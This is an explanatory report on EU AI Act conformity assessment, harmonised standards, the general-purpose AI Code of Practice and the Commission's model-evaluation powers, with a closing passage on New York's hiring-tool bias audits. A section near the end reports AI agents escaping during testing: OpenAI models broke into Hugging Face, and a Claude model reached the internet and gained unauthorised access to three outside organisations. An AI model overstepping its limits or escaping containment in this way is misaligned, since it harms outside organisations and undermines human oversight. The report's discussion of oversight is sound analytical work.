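
Accreditation for this work generally follows a different standard from the one for certifiers of management systems. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names, report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for Annex VII. This makes sense because an Annex VII assessor has to judge the product's technical documentation as well as the company's procedures.

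If a notified body stops meeting the conditions, the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can step in if the national authority fails to act. When a body loses its designation, its certificates can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body agrees in writing to take over and finish its own assessment within a year.

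### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the Omnibus on 16 June, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

The rules for systems in Annex III, such as the hiring tool and the face-recognition software, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as the lung-scan software, apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the software company launches its hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it can keep selling the tool without ever assessing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply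 by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The new Article 43 also strengthens the assessment of AI in regulated products. Under the original text, the assessor checked the technical documentation but did not have to audit the provider's quality management system unless the product law required it. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-off check is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because much depends on how the company responds when something changes. The Commission's proposal would have added the quality-system audit but dropped the compulsory technical checks. They think this would have let some assessors approve a company's procedures without examining its AI. The final law requires the quality-system audit, the technical checks and the periodic audits in Annex VII.

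Bodies that already assess products under the eleven product laws may temporarily assess high-risk AI without a separate designation under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence in AI against four paragraphs of Article 31. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for a single application and assessment, these can cover both that law and the AI Act.

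According to the law's explanatory recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duty to assess AI in products begins. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying and sets no rule for what happens while an application is pending. If authorities follow the recital, the concession will help only manufacturers that seek assessment well before the rules apply.

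Fewer products now fall under Article 43 because machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, whose products mostly follow their own sectoral laws. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Jacobs and colleagues note that the machinery law itself still requires an outside assessor for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI is also no longer high-risk just because it is in a product that needs outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference.

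By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that providers need not meet the same requirement twice. This could shorten the list of AI requirements that the assessor of the lung-scan software has to check. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the year as 2028, but the Official Journal has 2027.

The Commission now picks the assessor for some high-risk systems. Its AI Office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly. The AI Office's remit over systems built on a company's own model excludes regulated products,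 so the main candidates are biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition service that a large AI company builds on its own model.

### Too few assessors

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies. That list is the only authoritative source for how many bodies each country has designated, because trade reports deal mostly with accreditation and delays and give no reliable total by country.

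The best-known case shows how easily accreditation is confused with notification. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited for AI biometric systems under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described it as the first "officially authorized" organisation to carry out the assessments. But accreditation attests only to competence. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may perform conformity assessments under the Act, and that notification officially informs the Commission and other member states that an authority has verified and designated the body.

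EU member states were slow to set up notifying authorities, and a testing company cannot become a notified body until its country has one. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their deadline of 2 August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that late appointments were holding up the designation of bodies for medical AI.

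In October 2025 Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess medical devices, warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members have a commercial interest in quick designation, but their warning deserves some weight because they went through a similar process when the EU replaced its medical-device laws.

The recitals of the Omnibus cite two reasons for the delay: late standards and guidance, and the slow establishment of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. In biometrics, the first problem worsens the second, because without a standard every provider must use a notified body, which increases demand for the scarcest assessors. The shortage is a weaker reason for delaying the rules on hiring tools, whose providers do not need a notified body, although they too were waiting for standards and guidance.

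### Penalties and enforcement

A provider whose system fails an assessment cannot sell it until it passes, but the failure does not itself lead to a fine. Article 99 sets the fines for companies that sell a system without the required assessment or break the Act's other rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the changes marked.

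A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Notified bodies that breach their own duties face the same maximum fine, so an assessor risks a fine as well as the loss of its designation. Giving a notified body or an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum for each of these fines is the lower of the two amounts.

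National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. They can demand documents, order corrections, and have a system withdrawn from the market or recalled. They can also challenge a provider's claim that its system isn't high-risk. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties, so enforcement may vary a good deal between countries.

The AI Office does this work for the systems it supervises. The European Union has given it power to inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose fines up to the same limits. The Office can also charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

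### Should more systems need an outside assessor?

Recital 125 of the original Act explains why the legislators relied so heavily on internal control. Professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but the risks of AI in areas like hiring are different, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The provider also knows its system best and can begin the assessment without waiting for an appointment. Software changes often, and every substantial modification requires a new assessment. If each one had to wait for a notified body, a company might delay even an update that made its tool fairer.

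Outside assessors would also have no agreed test for bias in hiring until a standard specifies how to measure it and how much is acceptable. Until then, the provider would pay for an extra opinion that gives applicants little certainty.

However, a company that assesses its own tool has an interest in passing it. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control includes only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, without an equivalent of the surveillance audits that a notified body carries out. A provider must still monitor its system after sale, but no outsider routinely checks whether it does. Authorities can investigate, but they need a reason to pick one company's file out of thousands. The usual warning signs of a dangerous product, such as injuries and complaints, may never appear, because a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection and cannot compare shortlisting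 rates for men and women.

Outside assessment can also fail. A notified body had approved the French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Still, an assessor under Annex VII could demand the hiring tool's data and run its own tests before the tool affected any applicant.

How reliable self-assessment is will depend largely on how often authorities inspect self-assessed systems. Regular inspections that sampled files and repeated the tests would give companies good reason to assess themselves honestly, and would make universal certification hard to justify. If inspections are rare, the declaration of conformity will offer little more assurance than the provider's word. There is no inspection record yet because the duties have not begun.

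The shortage of assessors justifies expanding outside assessment gradually, but it doesn't justify never expanding it, because testing companies are unlikely to train specialists in hiring or credit systems until a law requires their services. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure in whole or in part. It could, for instance, require an outside test of the most widely used hiring tools while letting providers audit their own procedures. That would require far fewer assessors than full certification, and someone other than the company selling the tool would review the 70% figure.

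## European harmonised standards as proof of compliance

The AI Act requires the software company to make its hiring tool appropriately accurate, but doesn't specify how to test its accuracy. The EU leaves those details to harmonised standards. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

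The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act took inspiration from product safety rules, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data protection and online platforms. By late October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only AI Act standard that carried the presumption. Many guides still use its draft label, prEN 18286.

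### From request to presumption

The Commission first issues a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It sent its first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

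The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021, and experts join it through the national bodies. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The observers explain the law and point out problems, but they don't vote or write the standards.

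A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies vote on it. The draft of EN 18286 reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025. The vote on the revised text closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July.

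The Commission next checks the published standard against the law and the original request. Its checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. The Commission sometimes hires consultants for this work but chose to use its own staff for AI. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

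The presumption begins only with that reference. The date for EN 18286 was 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that followed the same text in August could use it as guidance but did not benefit from the presumption.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object that a referenced standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

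### What the presumption does in a dispute

Suppose in 2028 a national authority doubts whether the software company has the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. If the company followed EN 18286, it can show the authority its records and rely on the presumption. The European Commission says the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities "to disprove conformity". The authority would have to show that the company didn't follow the standard, or that its system falls short of Article 17 anyway.

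Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company could instead design its own quality system. It would then have to explain how each part of that system satisfies Article 17 and persuade the authority that its reading of the law is right. A company that follows the standard has much of this argument made for it, because each referenced standard includes an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. A large company with its own lawyers and engineers may find a custom system worth the effort, but for a small one the standard is likely to be the only affordable choice.

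A company that departs from a standard can also be required to use a notified body, as with the face-recognition firm in the previous section. Following EN 18286 would not exempt the firm, because the standard covers Article 17, which is a duty on the provider and not a requirement for the system itself. Until the other standards are available, the firm would need a notified body however good its quality management was.

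The presumption covers only what the standard covers. EN 18286 concerns procedures, so complying with it doesn't establish whether a tool that shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate is acceptable. The authority could accept the company's quality system and still find that the company did too little about bias in its data. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law. Under Article 82, authorities can demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

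The software company can claim the presumption without a certificate, although an outside auditor's report might make the claim more convincing.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286 is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, describes the draft as turning Article 17 into governance, documentation and evidence controls that a company can implement and audit. To claim the presumption of conformity, a company must meet the mandatory clauses, which use the word "shall".

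The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable. Despite their apparent similarity, the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and doing so in this case would have been quicker than writing a new one.

ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lost contract or bad publicity can count. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is mainly concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 does require the software company to consider harm to applicants, but within a system designed to serve the company's own aims. An Article 17 system must keep the company in compliance with the Act, which includes monitoring the tool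 after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of its work, such as its internal audits and its records of who is responsible for what. It would still have to fill the gaps and then either meet EN 18286 or show directly that its system complies with Article 17. Even an international standard that fully matched the Act would give no presumption of conformity until the European bodies had adopted it and the Commission had referenced it.

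### Missed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), whose update of 21 October 2026 describes every standard except EN 18286 as still under development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave a more detailed account on 10 July, which is the basis for the other rows here:

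| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Referenced in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public enquiry until 16 July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry complete; new vote to follow |
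| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; enquiry expected September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; enquiry expected September 2026 |

Part of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The timing of the requests probably added to the delay, since the committee started work from a proposal that legislators were still changing. The committee also had to write its own quality standard because ISO/IEC 42001 was rejected.

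In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the measures allowed a draft to skip the separate formal vote if it did well enough at the enquiry stage.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk rules, for which the Commission had proposed a flexible start date. The rules for systems such as the hiring tool would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was available, or in December 2027 at the latest. SME United, which represents small businesses, favoured this kind of link. The technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates, which the final law uses. Companies therefore know when they must comply, but not whether standards will be ready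 by then.

The bias standard will probably be published close to the deadline. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its public enquiry to its listing in the Official Journal. If the bias standard entered enquiry in September 2026 and moved at the same speed, its reference would appear around September 2027, leaving the software company about three months to adapt before the rules apply. Skipping the formal vote could save some time. However, bias is a more contentious subject than quality management, and a poor result at the enquiry stage could easily delay the standard by those three months.

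### The Commission's fallback

If the standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it writes itself. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) lists grounds for doing so, including delay, a standard that doesn't comply with the request, and insufficient attention to fundamental rights. If a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should consider that before adopting common specifications.

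Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient. That reply predates the postponement, but its reasons still seem relevant, since the committee has technical experts and industry is more likely to follow rules it helped to write. Guidance is a weaker substitute for common specifications because it gives no presumption of conformity. If the bias standard is still delayed in mid-2027, the Commission will have to decide quickly whether to adopt common specifications,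 since publishing them in November would be of little use to a company that must comply in December.

### Private committees and fundamental rights

JTC 21 has to deal with questions that no experiment can answer, such as how to measure unfairness towards women in a hiring tool, and perhaps how much of it to allow. A committee writing a toy standard, by contrast, might decide how much force it should take to pull off a doll's eye, which engineers can mostly settle by testing.

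The Commission's checklist makes the bias standard particularly hard to write. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which favours a definite limit, such as a minimum shortlisting rate. But it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a limit of 80% looks very much like an interpretation of discrimination law. If the committee instead requires only that companies choose and document a limit, the software company could pick 65% and claim the presumption of conformity because it followed the procedure.

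Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 16% of the representatives in the group's own sample came from academia and 9% from civil society. It also notes that the consumer, environmental and trade-union organisations with an official role in EU standardisation have no vote.

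By contrast, in JTC 21's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the questionnaire's total includes two more groups, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission told the campaigners that it had no documents showing who the experts work for.

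The standards bodies can point to the public enquiry, open to everyone, and to outside groups' role in the drafting. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. A small-business association leads the working group that wrote the standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission adds that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the standards' main users.

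These are reasonable arguments for including industry, but they don't show that other interests have comparable influence. Drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can staff much more easily than a charity. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade-union confederation €366,000, and those sums cover their standards work on every kind of product, not just AI.

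The EU's Court of Justice has come to treat harmonised standards more like law. In 2016, its *James Elliott Construction* ruling held that they form part of EU law and emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of several toy-safety standards, which the standards bodies sell. The Commission refused, citing commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the court ruled against the Commission, holding that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards because people should have free access to the law. The court did not decide whether the standards are protected by copyright.

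The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that reading, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but the same right doesn't cover JTC 21's discussions about bias. The right applies to a standard only after the committee has decided what goes in it.

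The Ombudsman decided the complaint on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. Publishing the experts' employers and clients would be an easy first step. It would at least settle the argument about who is on the committee, though it would not make the committee more balanced.

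## EU rules for general-purpose models: a voluntary code and official evaluations

The software company from the earlier sections might build its hiring tool on a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. The AI Act regulates that model separately from the tool. The model's developer doesn't need a certificate to sell it in the EU, even if it is among the most capable in the world. But developers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to use outside evaluators, and the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

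### What the Act requires

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, sets further duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.

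Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the evaluation, so the developer's own staff can do it. Notified bodies have no role, because the procedures in Article 43 apply only to high-risk systems.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory carries out a full assessment before release and repeats the relevant parts when something important changes, for example after a serious incident.

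Independent external evaluators must test the model as part of this assessment, alongside the signatory's own staff. A signatory doesn't need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Signatories make this comparison separately for each risk. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at helping with weapons, its developer needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks but may not need them for weapons.

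A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A newer model can serve as a reference once it has gone through the full assessment. A developer that releases many slightly improved models could therefore compare each one with the last, and no single improvement would be large enough to require outside evaluation. The developer would have to justify every comparison to the Commission's AI Office, which might notice the pattern.

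A signatory is also excused if it looked early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and appropriate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. They don't need accreditation, but the signatory must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office. The Code defines independence more strictly than ISO/IEC standards do, since an evaluator may have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. It doesn't say whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. A fee probably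 does if it provides most of the evaluator's income, but probably doesn't if the contract is one of many.

Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them in detail, and a user may later find a way around the refusal. The signatory must provide computing power, engineering support and enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The signatory may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. Many of these promises are qualified by words like "adequate" and "as appropriate", so a signatory and an evaluator could easily disagree about what access is due.

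After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further testing, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, reports to the client in confidence.

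Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them; the outside evaluation has no pass mark. If the model doesn't meet the criteria, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess it before going ahead. The code (Samwald et al.) requires the signatory's report to the AI Office to include the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality permits, and to explain whether and how their input affected the decision. The public gets at most a summary without the sensitive parts, so customers might not learn that a company released a model despite an evaluator's warning, though the AI Office should.

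Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year for both compliance and adequacy, but they may do this themselves.

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, but that doesn't prove they refused to sign. Several signatories are small companies that probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

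Developers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission says signing reduces their administrative burden and gives them more legal certainty. However, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, which an authority has to rebut. No such standard is available yet for general-purpose models, because EN 18286 is for high-risk systems. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. For example, the AI Office could accept that Anthropic had followed the Code fully and still find that it had assessed a particular risk too superficially to satisfy Article 55.

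*Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta, for example, would have to describe its own tests and safeguards and persuade the Commission that they fulfil each duty. It would not have to hire outside evaluators, but it might have to explain why internal testing was enough. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so this is an informed impression, though not an official position. If it is right, the AI Office also uses the Code to assess companies that rejected it.

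### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could engage with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web. The Commission has been able to compel access since 2 August 2026.

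Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model for two reasons. The office can check whether a developer is complying if the information it has obtained is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the board of member-state representatives. It may also start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

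*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets detailed rules for the European Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models. The Commission can ask for source code, for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but the Commission, unlike a notified body seeking to examine a high-risk system's parameters, doesn't have to exhaust every other method first.

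The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose them from the scientific panel, through a public call or through a procurement procedure. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic ban might exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because they learned by working with developers.

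The Commission appoints the experts, though a developer can object to one. This avoids the weakness of letting a company choose its own examiner, as happens in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, most notified-body assessments and the Code's own evaluations.

Developers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for high-risk systems. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own". The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for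 a written reply.

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model yet, and staffing may limit how often it can. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A team of that size could examine a few models closely but would probably need outside experts to test every major release.

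### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers involves AI agents that escaped during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one.

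OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The answers on external evaluation should show the AI Office how far signatories have kept their promises under the Code about outside evaluators.

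On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it could open them in December, but the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission would have to close the case if it found no grounds for a fine.

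### Whether the Act covers research

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents because both happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies the two provisions behind this argument. Article 2(8) excludes research and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point from the definition of a general-purpose model. On this reading, an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, so its developer can't breach Article 55 by testing it carelessly.

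The main argument for applying the duty before release is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But development also continues after release, so the word "development" would have a purpose in Article 55 even if the duty began only at release. The Code explicitly covers development before release, and both companies signed it, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

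A developer can also place a model on the market without selling it, by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. The Commission might be able to rely on this rule if OpenAI or Anthropic was already using one of the escaped models in its everyday work. The rule would be harder to apply to a model that had only run in tests.

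The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well, even though the agents reached real organisations.

Much therefore depends on whether each model was already on sale in the EU at the time. If it was, the developer could hardly claim an exemption for pre-market research. If it had never left the company, the lawyers' reading seems closer to the Act's text, and the Commission would have to rely more on the Act's purpose. The Commission could argue that a model is most likely to cause this kind of accident before its developer has finished testing it and adding safeguards.

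The Commission could also avoid the dispute by investigating models that OpenAI and Anthropic have already released. Under the Code, a serious incident involving one model can be a reason to update the risk report on a similar one. The AI Office could ask whether the companies reconsidered their released models after the escapes, and whether any outside evaluator took part.

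## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The EU will have providers assess such tools themselves, starting in December 2027. New York's law is much narrower than the EU's, but it has been in effect long enough for researchers and a state auditor to examine the results.

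### What the law requires

The employer must obtain the audit, not the company that made the tool, because a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software firms elsewhere. If the hospital group from the earlier sections uses the ranking tool to fill jobs in New York, it must obtain the audit. Employment agencies have the same duty.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the law covers. A tool must use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a ranking. Software that only transcribes interviews doesn't count. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

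Suppose the hospital group gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and a recruiter's opinion and a phone interview 30% each. The tool then needs an audit. If the group changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the same tool no longer needs one, even for the same applicants.

An auditor is not independent if it has ever helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also may not have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. In practice the employer or vendor hires the auditor, so the department evidently doesn't treat the fee as a financial interest. The rule requires "objective and impartial judgment" but sets no qualifications.

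The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it started using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Some law firms' summaries wrongly describe this provision as a right to opt out.

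Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. At one violation a day, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year.

### Calculating an impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose 1,500 people apply to the hospital group and the tool shortlists 540 of them:

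| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
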